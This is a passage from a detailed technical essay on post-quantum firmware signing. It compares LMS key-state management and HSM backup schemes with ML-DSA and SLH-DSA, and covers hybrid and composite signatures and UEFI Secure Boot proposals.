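A manufacturer can depend less on its oldest HSM by using the arrangement Kelly recommends, in which the key that matches the fuses signs only a list of further keys. Those can be ordinary LMS keys held in several HSMs. Once the list is signed, the manufacturer can lose the oldest HSM and still issue firmware, although it can no longer change the list. The chip has to check two signatures, much as it would with a multi-tree scheme, but each is an ordinary single-tree LMS signature. The NSA's ban on multi-tree schemes does not obviously cover this arrangement, though a vendor would want that confirmed.

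Aging hardware is also a problem for multi-tree keys. If the HSM holding the top tree fails, nobody can sign the roots of new lower trees, so Cooper and colleagues advise creating all the lower trees at the start. That means buying every HSM at the start too, including some that may sit unused for years. If someone gets the top HSM to sign the root of an outsider's tree, the outsider can sign firmware that every chip will accept.

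### One tree in eight sectors

Sectors let several HSMs each hold part of the same single-tree key. The LMS tree from the previous section has a height of 15 and 24-byte hashes. Cutting it three levels below the root leaves $2^3 = 8$ smaller trees, or sectors, each of height 12 with $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ one-time keys. Sector 0 covers leaves 0 to 4,095, sector 1 covers leaves 4,096 to 8,191, and so on. Each sector has its own random seed, so an HSM that holds one seed can't compute the one-time keys of any other sector.

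A signature still needs 15 tree hashes to connect its leaf to the root. An HSM with sector 5 can compute 12 of them from its own seed. The other three depend on seeds it doesn't have, so it stores them from the day the manufacturer created the key:

- the root of sector 4
- the node above sectors 6 and 7
- the node above sectors 0 to 3.

These take 72 bytes and are not secret. The finished signature is still 1,620 bytes long, and the chip checks it the same way as it would without sectors.

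Suppose the manufacturer puts sector 0 in an HSM in one city and sector 1 in another, and releases firmware every week. Twenty years of releases take 1,040 signatures, and each sector has 4,096 keys. If the first HSM fails after 600 signatures, the remaining 3,496 keys in sector 0, about a tenth of the tree, are lost. The second HSM signs the next release with leaf 4,096, so no key is reused and its operators do not need to know where the first one stopped.

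Wiggers and colleagues present separate seeds as a way to contain damage, since an attacker who extracts one seed learns nothing about the others. This helps firmware less than it seems to, because an attacker with one sector's seed can still sign any firmware unless the chip can be made to reject that sector's leaves.

Two rules in SP 800-208 would have to change for sectors to solve the problem of ageing HSMs. The first requires the HSM to derive every one-time key in an LMS tree from the same seed, which rules out separate seeds even if each HSM creates its own sector and never exports it. The second is the export ban, which rules out creating all the sectors in one HSM and distributing them. The root depends on every leaf, so all eight sectors must exist before the manufacturer fuses the root. The manufacturer would therefore need eight HSMs at the start unless export were allowed, in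 which case it could keep six unused sectors in encrypted storage for HSMs that have not been built yet.

### Moving a key or storing part of it

An HSM can also transfer the whole key, with its counter, to a newer machine and delete its own copy. This suits planned replacement, but the operator has to act before the old HSM fails. If the transfer succeeds but the deletion fails, both machines have the same key and counter. Some designs move only part of the unused capacity or merge what is left in two machines, which creates more chances for the ranges to overlap.

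The most thorough backup method in RFC 10033 backs up only one-time keys that have never signed anything, so the backup has no counter that could go out of date. The HSM creates an extra lower tree from a fresh seed and signs the tree's root with the top tree. It exports the seed, a hash of the seed, the signature and the number of the top-tree key that made the signature, then deletes its own copies of the seed and the lower tree.

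If all the HSMs fail, the operator loads the first unused seed into a new HSM, which rebuilds the lower tree. The operator then erases that seed from the backup and compares its hash with the stored one. With minor changes, this procedure also works for a single tree divided into sectors, which would remove the conflict with CNSA 2.0 but not the conflict with SP 800-208.

The backup medium can also fail, so a prudent operator will keep two. After a restore, the operator must erase the seed from both, or a later restore could regenerate the same tree. Anyone who steals the seed could sign without an HSM, so the encryption protecting it matters as much as the HSM did.

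Cooley suggested a simpler scheme, which keeps the seed in backup hardware and records the counter both in the HSM and on paper before releasing each signature. In the discussion that Moody started, Sebastien Riou of PQShield, which sells post-quantum cryptography, had similarly proposed backing up the seed like an ordinary key and having separate HSMs maintain the counter. Simo Sorce of Red Hat objected that a seed without its counter is easier to misuse, and that signing would stop whenever one of the HSMs was unreachable. Riou replied that a delay of a day or two rarely matters for a firmware release.

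Sorce's first worry is the stronger one, but firmware signers have a large safety margin that neither of them used. A restored counter only has to be high enough to avoid reusing a leaf. A manufacturer with 32,768 keys and about 1,000 releases to sign can skip 1,000 leaves after every restore and still have plenty left, if the HSM allows it. The leaf numbers in published signatures give a minimum to start from.

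All these procedures depend on people who may leave long before the key expires. Wiggers and colleagues want operators to train successors, to require several people to approve each sensitive step and to practise recovery. Recovery is awkward to practise because the normal way to test an RSA backup is to restore it and sign something. With LMS, that would use up a one-time key and put a second copy of the private key into service. Comparing the hash of a stored seed is safer.

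### Tying leaves to versions, dates or blocks

The remaining designs try to make key reuse less likely by avoiding a counter that is updated at every signature. One design ties each one-time key to a firmware version. In an example by Wiggers and colleagues, versions 1.0 to 1.99 use the first 100 keys and versions 2.0 to 2.99 use the next 100. An operator who restores an old backup can tell from the version number which key comes next. If a release fails halfway, the team must give the fixed build a new version number, because signing it under the same number would reuse the key. The team must also move to version 2.0 after version 1.99, even if the product has changed little.

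Under SP 800-208, the HSM selects the leaf, and an outside system cannot request a particular one. The manufacturer can still compare each signature's leaf number with the one expected for that firmware version, and withhold the signature if they differ.

Another design assigns each leaf key to a time period. For example, a tree with 1,024 keys might be split into eight periods of 128 keys, with the signer discarding any unused keys when a period ends. If an HSM fails, the operator loads a copy of the seed into a new one and waits for the next period, none of whose keys can have been used. For a 20-year product with 32,768 keys, quarterly periods allow 409 signatures each but could delay an urgent security fix by three months. Monthly periods allow 136 signatures each and cut the longest wait to a month. An operator who cannot wait can move the clock forward to the next period, but the clock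 will then stay ahead of the real date.

An HSM that selects one-time keys by time depends on its clock. If the clock runs backwards, the HSM returns to used keys, and if an attacker moves it forward, the HSM discards unused ones. Keeping a counter seems better than keeping reliable time for 20 years, at least for a signer that issues a few releases a month.

With reserved intervals, the HSM saves a counter that is, say, 100 leaves ahead, then signs up to 100 times before it has to save again. A power cut wastes the remaining leaves in the block but never causes a leaf to be reused. This is useful where saving is slow or unreliable. As worded, SP 800-208 calls for a save at every signature, so a testing laboratory might object even though the result is at least as safe. The manufacturer needs a somewhat taller tree to cover the wasted leaves, which generally lengthens signatures by 2% to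 12%. Several HSMs could share a key by reserving different blocks, but they would need copies of the seed and a dependable way to avoid reserving the same block.

### What HSM makers have built

Crypto4A, a Canadian HSM maker, has published one of the more detailed accounts of a working system. Jim Goodman wrote in the discussion under Moody's announcement that the company had used HSS, the multi-tree version of LMS, to sign its own HSMs' firmware since 2018. The system divides each key into sectors and separates creating the key from "provisioning" a sector, which operators must do before they can sign with that sector. They can then sign in several places at once and recover from the loss of one. Goodman believed this was the same as one of the schemes in Kelsey's presentation.

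He asked NIST for three changes: a common export format that includes the stored tree hashes, permission to use a separate seed for each sector, and a looser export rule. A common format would let a customer move a key to another maker's HSM, which matters if the key has to stay in use after the first HSM's maker has closed.

More than six years of use is encouraging, but the vendor is describing its own product, and Goodman also co-wrote RFC 10033. Paul Hoffman, who guided that document through the IETF, said it was not a statement of best practice because its suggestions rest on "theory, not proven practice". Riou reported that large HSM makers and signing services mostly liked his proposals but kept asking whether NIST's validation programmes would accept them.

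Validation has been slow for XMSS. Dave Wheeler had been using XMSS in several projects since 2021 and expected to create production keys late in 2026. In December 2025 he was still waiting for NIST's test vectors, the sample inputs and outputs against which laboratories test an implementation. Silberg replied without giving a date. A year earlier, the NSA had said that validated LMS and XMSS were both on the market, which looks premature for XMSS. The delay is another practical reason to prefer LMS. There is also little public evidence on how individual HSM models save their counters, so a buyer should ask for the design and test it by cutting the power during signing.

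There seems to be no public report of a manufacturer reusing a one-time key from a production LMS or XMSS key, or of a software flaw that led to such reuse. SP 800-208 and RFC 10033 cite none. This is weak reassurance because few products have used these schemes for long. Reuse could also go unnoticed, since both signatures are valid and no error message appears.

A public log of all signatures would expose a repeated leaf number, as Wiggers and colleagues suggest. A private log would help the manufacturer more, because a separate system could record every leaf number and, before release, block any signature that repeats one. This log needs no secrets, works with every design in the table and does not depend on the HSM's own counter being correct.

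### Running out of one-time keys

A manufacturer can also lose the ability to sign by using up all the one-time keys in the tree, even if its HSM still works. Riou thought this unlikely. A key that can produce 32,768 signatures would last 89 years at one release a day, and he challenged the mailing list to name a use that needed more.

Stefan-Lukas Gazdag works at genua, a German security company that introduced XMSS for its software updates in 2017 and 2018. He answered that some companies sign developers' builds, nightly builds and separate modules, which can add up to hundreds of signatures a day. Sorce said some vendors build hundreds of packages a day, or even a thousand. At 300 signatures a day, a tree of height 15 lasts 109 days and one of height 20 lasts less than ten years. LMS also allows trees of height 25, which would last about 300 years at that rate.

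Riou answered that nobody should sign test builds with a production key. A test build signed that way runs on every device in the field, which is dangerous even if the key can sign without limit. He wanted separate test keys and a new production key for each product or major release. Gazdag agreed that this removes many signatures, but pointed out that some test builds leave the laboratory and need their own well-protected signing key.

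Much of the disagreement arose because Riou and Sorce were thinking about different software. Riou was thinking of boot code of a few kilobytes, while Sorce was thinking of a Linux distribution with thousands of packages. Riou would not use LMS for such a distribution either. For the first stage of a chip's firmware, Riou's numbers are more realistic, provided the manufacturer enforces the separation between test and production keys.

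State management also has to limit how fast the HSM signs. A faulty build script that requests one signature a second would use up 32,768 keys in about nine hours, and an attacker with access to the signing service could do the same on purpose. With a limit of ten signatures a day, the keys would last almost nine years, which leaves time to notice the problem. Wiggers and colleagues recommend that when a chosen number of keys remains, an operator gets a warning that they must acknowledge and cannot easily skip. If the keys are divided into sectors, each sector needs its own warning.

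When an ordinary server key is running low on signatures, the operator should create a new key. If the root key is in fuses and the chip accepts no other key, the manufacturer can only ration the remaining signatures, so the low-signature warning should come while there are still enough for the rest of the product's life.

Because LMS needs so many precautions, Sorce and Mike Ounsworth both asked why anyone would repair it instead of moving to SLH-DSA, whose keys operators can back up by copying. Riou replied that LMS is faster and simpler for the chip.

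## Stateless alternatives: ML-DSA and SLH-DSA

ML-DSA and SLH-DSA need no counter, so copying or restoring the signing key is as safe as it is with RSA. NIST announced ML-DSA (FIPS 204) and SLH-DSA (FIPS 205) in the Federal Register (2024). A firmware signer has to decide whether their larger signatures, and ML-DSA's newer mathematics, are worse than managing state for 20 years.

### How ML-DSA signs

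An ML-DSA verification key is a set of equations with small errors in them. It contains a 32-byte seed, from which the chip generates a large matrix $A$, and a vector

$$t = As_1 + s_2,$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the secret part and all arithmetic is modulo 8,380,417. In ML-DSA-87, $s_1$ has 1,792 entries and $s_2$ has 2,048, all between −2 and 2. Without $s_2$, ordinary algebra would recover $s_1$ quickly. With it, each step of the algebra multiplies the errors until they swamp the answer. Cryptographers call this problem learning with errors, and the best known attacks on it search for unusually short vectors in a lattice with thousands of dimensions.

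To sign firmware, the HSM takes four steps:

1. **Commit.** It picks a random vector $y$ with 1,792 entries of up to about 524,000 in size, computes $Ay$ and rounds the result coarsely.
2. **Challenge.** It hashes the firmware together with the rounded result. The hash determines a challenge $c$, which has 60 entries of 1 or −1 and otherwise zeros.
3. **Respond.** It computes $z = y + cs_1$.
4. **Reject and retry.** If any entry of $z$ is too close to the edge of its range, or if the secret could have changed the rounding, it discards everything and starts again with a new $y$.

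The signature consists of $z$, the hash that gives $c$, and a short hint that corrects the rounding. The chip computes $Az - ct$, which equals $Ay - cs_2$. No entry of $cs_2$ is larger than 120, so the coarse rounding gives the same result as in step 1. The chip hashes that result with the firmware and checks that it gets the same challenge. It also checks that every entry of $z$ is small, because large solutions to the equations are easy to find. Finding small ones is a second lattice problem, called short integer solution.

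The fourth step protects the secret. Suppose $y$ were a single number between −100 and 100, and $cs_1$ were between −5 and 5. From a response of 103, an observer could infer that $cs_1$ was at least 3. If the signer discards every response beyond ±95, all the remaining values are equally likely whatever the secret is. With the real parameters, an attempt passes the first test about 66% of the time and the second about 39%, so the HSM makes nearly four attempts per signature on average.

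Two signatures with the same $y$ and different challenges would reveal $s_1$, much as a repeated nonce does in ECDSA. ML-DSA avoids this by computing $y$ from the firmware, a secret and normally fresh random bytes, so it needs no record of earlier signatures.

### How SLH-DSA does without a counter

SLH-DSA has so many keys that the signer can pick one at random each time. The smallest version in FIPS 205, SLH-DSA-SHA2-128s, has $2^{63}$ of them. The signer hashes the firmware with a random value, and part of the digest selects the key. A manufacturer that signs 1,040 weekly releases over 20 years has about a one-in-17-trillion chance of selecting the same key twice.

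Even that would do no harm, because the keys at the bottom of the tree are few-time keys instead of one-time keys. Each has 14 groups of 4,096 secret values, and the rest of the digest selects one value from each group for the signer to reveal. After two signatures with the same key, an attacker knows at most two values in each group. A new digest selects only known values with probability

$$\left(\frac{2}{4096}\right)^{14} = 2^{-154}.$$

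By comparison, an attacker can forge from two LMS signatures with the same one-time key in roughly $2^{47}$ tries.

A single tree with $2^{63}$ leaves is too large to build, so SLH-DSA uses seven layers of small trees. Each tree has 512 one-time keys, which sign the roots of the trees below or, in the lowest layer, the few-time keys. The signer rebuilds only the seven trees on the path it needs. A one-time key may sign repeatedly, but it always signs the same value. The layers account for 4,928 of the signature's 7,856 bytes, the few-time key for 2,912, and the random value for 16.

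### Smaller signatures with a lower limit

SLH-DSA's tree is large because NIST's original call for proposals required full security for $2^{64}$ signatures per key, a requirement that has little to do with firmware. *Smaller Sphincs+* (Fluhrer and Dang, 2024) explains this requirement. *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, 2026) proposes a limit of $2^{24}$, or 16.8 million, signatures per key for firmware, software and certificates. At 300 signatures a day, a key would last 153 years.

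Slides by Dang (2025), in *Smaller SLH-DSA*, give the savings:

| Strength, bits | Signature in FIPS 205, bytes | Signature in the draft, bytes | Hashes to check, FIPS 205 | Hashes to check, draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 7,856 | 3,856 | 2,214 | 311 |
| 192 | 16,224 | 7,752 | 3,183 | 526 |
| 256 | 29,792 | 14,944 | 4,692 | 602 |

The draft's 128-bit version replaces the seven layers with one tree of 4.2 million few-time keys. Key reuse is likely, and a signer who reaches the limit will have used each key four times on average. To compensate, each key has six groups of 16.8 million values, so a forger who has seen two signatures from the same key still has only a $2^{-138}$ chance per try.

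Security declines slowly if a signer exceeds the limit, which leaves far more room for error than LMS. By Dang's figures, the 128-bit version still provides 112 bits of security after about 160 million signatures. Two HSMs can hold the same key without coordinating, as long as their combined signature count stays well below the limit.

Signing is slow because each signature takes about 1.45 billion hashes, 664 times the work of the standard version. Dang estimates that storing the tree would cut signing time to 13.8 seconds on a machine that needs 0.1 seconds for a standard signature. At that speed, reaching the limit would take more than seven years of continuous signing. Storing only 4 kilobytes of the tree reduces the work to 307 million hashes, according to *An implementation optimization for SP800-230 and different parameter sets* (Fluhrer, 2026). A firmware team that signs a few releases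 a month can wait a minute or two for each signature.

The draft came out in April 2026, and NIST took comments until 12 June. In Ericsson's *Comments on SP 800-230 IPD (Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets)* (2026), Mattsson urged NIST to publish without delay and said it was already too late for some systems that had migrated, such as OpenTitan. Fluhrer suggested parameters with slightly smaller signatures but doubted that NIST could still switch. NIST still listed SP 800-230 as a draft in late August, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

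This timing is awkward for a chip whose design freezes in 2027. The draft's hash chains have four or eight values where FIPS 205 uses 16, so ROM code written only for the existing versions would reject the new signatures. In *SLH-DSA non-standard chain lengths*, conduition (2026) asked NIST to make the FIPS 205 algorithms support more chain lengths. Moody answered that NIST had no plans to revise the standard and pointed to the draft. A manufacturer could build the draft version into ROM now, but if NIST changes a single parameter, the chip will never meet the final standard.

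### Size and speed in a boot check

*Post-Quantum Secure Boot on the NXP i.MX95 Cortex-M7* (Ishikiriyama, September 2026) reports timings for wolfBoot, a bootloader that Ishikiriyama's company, wolfSSL, sells. On an Arm Cortex-M7 core at 800 MHz, checking an ML-DSA-87 signature and starting a one-kilobyte program took 5.25 milliseconds, compared with 2.18 milliseconds using ECDSA on the P-256 curve. With a 54-kilobyte operating system instead, the ML-DSA boot took 7.4 milliseconds because the chip had more firmware to hash.

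She did not time the hash-based schemes, but she measured SHA-256 on the same core at 29.2 mebibytes per second, or about 2.1 microseconds per 64-byte block. Most hashes in these schemes fit in one block, so the schemes' running time can be roughly estimated from this figure. The XMSS estimate instead multiplies the LMS figure by the XMSS-to-LMS ratio that Romansky and colleagues measured on an x86 computer.

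| Scheme | Verification key, bytes | Signature, bytes | Check on the Cortex-M7, ms | Signatures per key | State | Security depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMS, 192-bit, height 15, $w=4$ | 48 | 1,620 | about 0.9 (estimate) | 32,768 | Yes | Hash function |
| XMSS, 192-bit, height 16 | 52 | 1,636 | about 5 (estimate) | 65,536 | Yes | Hash function |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 5.25 (measured) | No practical limit | No | Structured lattices |
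| SLH-DSA-SHA2-128s | 32 | 7,856 | about 5 (estimate) | $2^{64}$ | No | Hash function |
| SLH-DSA, 128-bit draft | 32 | 3,856 | about 0.7 (estimate) | 16.8 million | No | Hash function |
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 | 64 | 2.18 (measured) | No practical limit | No | Elliptic curves, which a CRQC breaks |

The estimates are probably somewhat low, since hashing short inputs adds overhead that a throughput test doesn't show. They also assume that the processor's caches are on. With the caches off, SHA-256 ran at 1.1 mebibytes per second, about 27 times slower, and the LMS check would take roughly 24 milliseconds. A ROM that runs before the caches are enabled may be that slow unless the chip has a hardware hash unit.

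The schemes in the table differ in strength. ML-DSA-87 is designed for NIST's highest level, and SLH-DSA at that level takes 4,692 hashes and almost 30 kilobytes. SLH-DSA-SHA2-128s is designed for the lowest level, but a quantum computer running Grover's algorithm at ten billion hashes a second would still need more than 50 years to break it. Ericsson asks NIST to state that this level will stay approved until at least 2060, because many users hesitate to use it in new products.

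D'Onghia and Lioy prefer hash-based schemes for secure boot. They cite studies of LMS and SPHINCS+ (the design behind SLH-DSA) in boot checks, and an evaluation in which hash-based schemes performed best at verification. They also think SLH-DSA's overhead limits it to niche uses with high security needs. That judgment fits a server signing thousands of messages a second better than firmware, because a boot image usually has room for an 8-kilobyte signature and, on these estimates, SLH-DSA-SHA2-128s takes no longer to verify than ML-DSA-87.

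Ishikiriyama's ML-DSA bootloader takes 21,608 bytes of code, 940 fewer than the ECDSA version, because ML-DSA does not need arithmetic on very large integers. But it does need SHAKE, a relative of SHA-3, which a chip with only a SHA-256 unit would have to run in software.

### New attacks on lattices

The matrix $A$ in ML-DSA-87 has about 3.7 million entries, but they follow a pattern, so 14,336 numbers describe them all. Cryptographers call a lattice with such a pattern a structured lattice. Ryan explains that the best practical attacks ignore the pattern. Designers have assumed that a structured lattice is as hard to break as a generic one of the same size, but Anthropic's November attack shows that this assumption is wrong for blocks far larger than ML-DSA's.

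*Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Anthropic tried to extend the attack into a practical threat and could not. The company still regards ML-DSA as one of the strongest public-key algorithms, but it now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices. Anthropic's other three papers made it more confident in unstructured lattices. NIST has no signature standard based on unstructured lattices, so that added confidence is of little use to firmware signers for now.

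CIRG notes that Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly subexponential time. These attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. This result also concerns how difficulty grows with size, and CIRG does not suggest that it weakens the standards in use.

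News reports disagree about whether the lattice papers prompted the government's warning of 2 December. Chowdhary writes that Anthropic's disclosure contributed to it. YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026) reports that Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said his company had been briefed on the findings and that they were not the lattice research. Prince is better placed to know. The NSA also responded by pressing owners to adopt CNSA 2.0, which includes ML-DSA, and it would be unlikely to do that if it thought ML-DSA was failing.

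Weaknesses can also come from how a scheme uses a hard problem. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) reports that AI agents searching published constructions for flaws broke eight, several of them based on lattices. Every failure was in the construction, not the underlying problem. ML-DSA was not one of the eight, and it has had years of public review that most research designs never get. Still, AI has made this kind of search much easier, so a scheme that goes into ROM in 2027 will face far more scrutiny by 2040 than its designers could have arranged.

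A practical attack on ML-DSA-87 before 2040 still looks unlikely, though less so than a year ago, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability. Ryan advises current ML-DSA users to do nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce mistakes. Ryan also expects experts to need weeks or months to work out what the results mean. A manufacturer with a 2027 design freeze can wait for at least the first of their assessments.

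### Attacks on the signing device

D'Onghia and Lioy warn that ML-DSA is vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from a device's power use, timing or radio emissions. The signature contains both $z$ and $c$, and $z = y + cs_1$, so an attacker who learns $y$ can compute the secret $s_1$. Even partial information about $y$ can add up over many signatures. Rejected attempts also need protection, because a discarded $z$ could reveal something about the secret.

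Fault attacks are also a danger for ML-DSA, as they are for SLH-DSA. If the HSM signs the same firmware twice without adding random bytes, and an attacker disturbs the second run after it computes $y$, the two signatures can have the same $y$ but different challenges. Adding fresh random bytes each time prevents this.

These attacks matter much less for secure boot than for a payment card or a phone. The attacker has to get near the HSM, as with faults in an LMS signer, and an HSM that makes perhaps a thousand signatures in 20 years gives them little to measure. A manufacturer should ask the HSM maker what protection its ML-DSA code has, but side channels are a weak reason to prefer LMS.

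### The dispute over SLH-DSA

The NSA gives no specific reason for accepting ML-DSA-87 but excluding SLH-DSA. The nearest thing to one in its FAQ is a general remark that adding algorithms makes it harder for systems to work together, which the NSA admits matters less for firmware signing. A manufacturer controls both the signing software and the chip, so interoperability is a weak reason to exclude SLH-DSA here. Perhaps the NSA thinks that LMS and XMSS already cover the need for a hash-based option.

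Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is more cautious about lattices and recommends using ML-DSA together with an older scheme. It accepts hash-based signatures on their own, which makes them a hedge against better attacks on lattices. Ericsson reports that some European agencies require such combinations for ML-DSA during the migration, while no government requires them for SLH-DSA.

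The NSA also seems to trust hash functions more. As Ericsson points out, CNSA 2.0 requires the highest security level for ML-DSA but allows every standardised version of LMS and XMSS. The two agencies may therefore agree about the mathematics and differ mainly over which hash-based scheme is practical.

Recent guidance mostly favours stateless schemes. RFC 10033, whose five authors include two from the BSI, says that most applications should use SLH-DSA or schemes such as ML-DSA. Wiggers and colleagues reserve stateful schemes for cases where the alternatives are too slow or too large and the operator has very tight control over signing. Ericsson wants NIST to recommend stateless signatures in general, because the counter and the ban on exporting keys in stateful schemes give users chances "to shoot themselves in the foot".

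When NIST approved LMS and XMSS in 2020, it thought they best suited signers who could control the key carefully and who had to migrate before other post-quantum signature standards were ready. NIST published those standards, for ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, in August 2024. It still permits the stateful schemes, and FIPS 205 lists SP 800-208, which approved them, among the standards that civilian agencies may use.

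Because the NSA excludes SLH-DSA, a vendor to National Security Systems must choose between a stateful hash-based scheme and ML-DSA, which is stateless but lattice-based. A manufacturer with only commercial customers can avoid both state and lattices by using SLH-DSA. The NSA could give its vendors the same option by approving even one of the draft's versions for firmware, but the agency says in its FAQ that it has no plans to add future NIST standards.

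### When LMS is still the better choice

The shortage of validated ML-DSA products, one of the NSA's original reasons for starting with LMS, is disappearing. Design & Reuse's *FortifyIQ Announces CAVP‑Validated ML‑DSA Post‑Quantum Digital Signature Verification Library* reports that at least one library for checking ML-DSA signatures has passed the algorithm tests. An agency that signs its own firmware should also confirm that its HSM's certificate covers ML-DSA signing.

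LMS remains the better choice for a manufacturer that sells to National Security Systems, signs a few releases a month and has fixed its boot check in ROM. The manufacturer can reduce the risks of state with separate keys in separate HSMs, a log of leaf numbers and regular practice, but it can do nothing about a breakthrough in lattice mathematics after the chips have shipped. Spare LMS keys also take little space, since 54 LMS verification keys fit in the space of one ML-DSA-87 key.

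LMS also suits small chips. An LMS signature and public key together take 1,668 bytes, compared with 7,219 for ML-DSA-87, and a ROM that already contains SHA-256 needs little extra code. The size difference may be reason enough to choose LMS for a sensor that receives updates over a slow radio link.

The case for ML-DSA-87 is stronger if the manufacturer signs from several sites or produces hundreds of builds a day. A company that cannot promise to manage signing state carefully until 2043 is probably safer with ML-DSA-87, because a mistake with state is more likely than a mathematical breakthrough against lattices.

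A manufacturer with no government customers has little reason to use a stateful scheme. Compared with LMS, SLH-DSA-SHA2-128s adds about 6 kilobytes to each firmware image and perhaps 4 milliseconds to each boot on a processor like the Cortex-M7, but the manufacturer can back up its signing key as it always has.

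## Hybrid signing with two algorithms

A manufacturer can sign each firmware image with both ML-DSA and either RSA or an elliptic-curve algorithm, to avoid relying on one algorithm alone. How much this helps depends on the rule the chip uses to check the signatures. Under an "and" rule, the chip runs the firmware only if both signatures are valid, so a forger has to break both algorithms. Under an "or" rule, one valid signature is enough, so a forger has to break only the weaker algorithm.

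| Broken algorithm | "And" rule | "Or" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Safe | Safe |
| Classical only | Safe | Forgery possible |
| Post-quantum only | Safe | Forgery possible |
| Both | Forgery possible | Forgery possible |

People call signing with two algorithms hybrid whether the verifier requires both signatures or accepts either one. The NSA uses the word only when both are required, because under its definition an attacker must break every algorithm to defeat the scheme.

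Suppose an elliptic-curve scheme has a 40% chance of failing before a chip retires, ML-DSA has a 5% chance, and the two are independent. If the chip requires both signatures to be valid (the "and" rule), the chance that someone can forge firmware is $0.4 \times 0.05$, or 2%. If it accepts either one (the "or" rule), the chance is $0.4 + 0.05 - 0.02$, or 43%, slightly worse than using the elliptic curve alone. The "or" rule is meant to keep devices working while signers and chips change over at different times, and it adds no protection against forgery.

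Many manufacturers can support both old and new chips without an "or" rule that accepts either signature. If a product line includes old chips that check only RSA and new ones that check ML-DSA, one image can carry both signatures, and each chip can check the one it needs. The new chips need to accept RSA only if they must run code that has no ML-DSA signature yet.

### Removing one of the signatures

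If an image carries two ordinary signatures side by side, neither shows that the other should be there, and anyone can delete one. Cryptographers call this stripping. It does little harm to genuine firmware, because the code is still the manufacturer's. The danger comes from a boot check that verifies every signature it finds but does not require two. A forger who has broken ECDSA can then change the firmware, forge a new ECDSA signature and leave out the ML-DSA one, and the chip will boot with that single valid signature. The ROM or the fuses must therefore set the number of signatures required, because if the image sets it, either signature alone can be enough.

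The chip must also check that both keys come from the same pair. Suppose it accepts a main pair and a spare pair, each with one ML-DSA key and one elliptic-curve key. An attacker steals the ML-DSA signing key from the main pair and the elliptic-curve signing key from the spare. If the chip accepts any ML-DSA key together with any elliptic-curve key, the attacker can sign firmware, even though one key in each pair is still safe. The manufacturer can prevent this by hashing the two public keys in each pair together and burning that hash into the chip's fuses, so that the chip accepts two keys only if they belong to the same pair.

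*Hybrid Signature Spectrums*, an IETF guide by Bindel, Hale and colleagues, lists non-separability and backward compatibility among the design goals of hybrid signatures. Non-separability means that nobody can pass off half of a hybrid signature as a complete one. The two goals conflict, because an old chip can use a hybrid signature only by checking one half on its own.

### Composite signatures

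A composite signature packages both signatures as one object. In the IETF's *Composite ML-DSA* (2025), an earlier text of the specification, a composite key counts as a single key, and the cryptographic library does the work of combining the algorithms. The rest of the software handles one key and one signature. To sign firmware with ML-DSA-87 and ECDSA on the P-384 curve, the signer takes three steps:

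1. It hashes the firmware with SHA-512.
2. It builds a short message from a fixed prefix, a label for this combination of algorithms, an optional context string and the hash.
3. It signs the short message with both keys and joins the signatures end to end.

The chip rebuilds the short message and accepts the firmware only if both halves of the hybrid signature are valid. A build system can also send the HSM a 64-byte hash instead of the whole image.

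The label and the short message prevent stripping. ML-DSA takes an input called the context, which must be the same for the signer and the verifier. The composite scheme uses the label as the context, as shown by a line of its verification procedure that appears in Eastlake's *Telechat SECDIR Review of draft-ietf-lamps-pq-composite-sigs-15* (2026). A chip that expects an ordinary ML-DSA signature normally leaves the context empty, so it rejects the stripped ML-DSA signature. ECDSA has no context input, but the ECDSA signature covers the short message instead of the firmware, so a chip that checks only ECDSA signatures on firmware would reject it too.

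The short message does not normally contain the verification keys. A signer can add a hash of both keys as the context string, which makes each half valid only for that pair. The IETF text also warns against using a component key anywhere else, so a P-384 key already used to sign firmware for older chips should not become half of a composite key. A manufacturer that wants one image for old and new chips needs to attach both an ordinary classical signature and the composite signature.

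The specification is nearly finished. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which gives final approval to IETF standards, approved it on 22 April 2026 (*Protocol Action*, 2026). *Composite Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Algorithm (ML-DSA)* (Ounsworth, Gray and colleagues, 2026) covers certificates and is 234 pages long. It seems not to have received an RFC number by early December. The IESG has also approved a companion document for the Cryptographic Message Syntax, the successor to the signature format that PC firmware uses.

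Ounsworth and colleagues pair ML-DSA with RSA, ECDSA or one of two other elliptic-curve schemes. Many people in the working group asked for fewer combinations, but the IESG reports that somebody wanted each one. A chip's ROM needs to support only one combination, though a manufacturer that picks a rare one may have trouble finding an HSM that supports it.

Other researchers want to bind the two halves more tightly. *Compact, Efficient and Non-Separable Hybrid Signatures* proposes Silithium, which merges the internal steps of ML-DSA with those of an elliptic-curve scheme. The paper reports smaller signatures and faster operation than concatenating two separate signatures. The size saving cannot be large, because the elliptic-curve half of a composite signature is only about 100 of its more than 4,700 bytes.

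*SUF Hybrid Signature* (Prabel, 2026) aims for a stronger property, under which nobody can make a second valid signature on a message the signer has already signed. Composites with ECDSA lack this property, because anyone can turn one valid ECDSA signature into another by negating one number in it. This is acceptable for a boot check, because the second signature still covers the manufacturer's own firmware. For ROM code that will ship in 2029, the approved composite is a safer choice than either proposal.

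### The UEFI proposals

The largest planned use of composite signatures in booting is on PCs. UEFI is the standard interface between a PC's firmware and its operating system. UEFI Secure Boot checks the operating system's loader, drivers and the firmware on plug-in cards. These checks come after the chip's ROM check, and their keys are in rewritable flash memory instead of fuses. The firmware keeps one list of trusted certificates and image hashes and another of revoked ones.

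Under the current specification, firmware must reject an image if any of its signatures is on the revocation list. If Microsoft revoked its RSA certificate during a migration, PCs would reject every image with an RSA signature, even if the image also had a valid post-quantum one.

*Post-Quantum Cryptography: UEFI Specification Updates*, a white paper that Jiewen Yao of Intel and Sean Brogan of Microsoft edited in April 2026, proposes a different order of checks:

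1. If the image's hash is on the revocation list, the image fails.
2. Otherwise, if the hash is on the trusted list, the image passes.
3. Otherwise, if any one signature is trusted and not revoked, the image passes.
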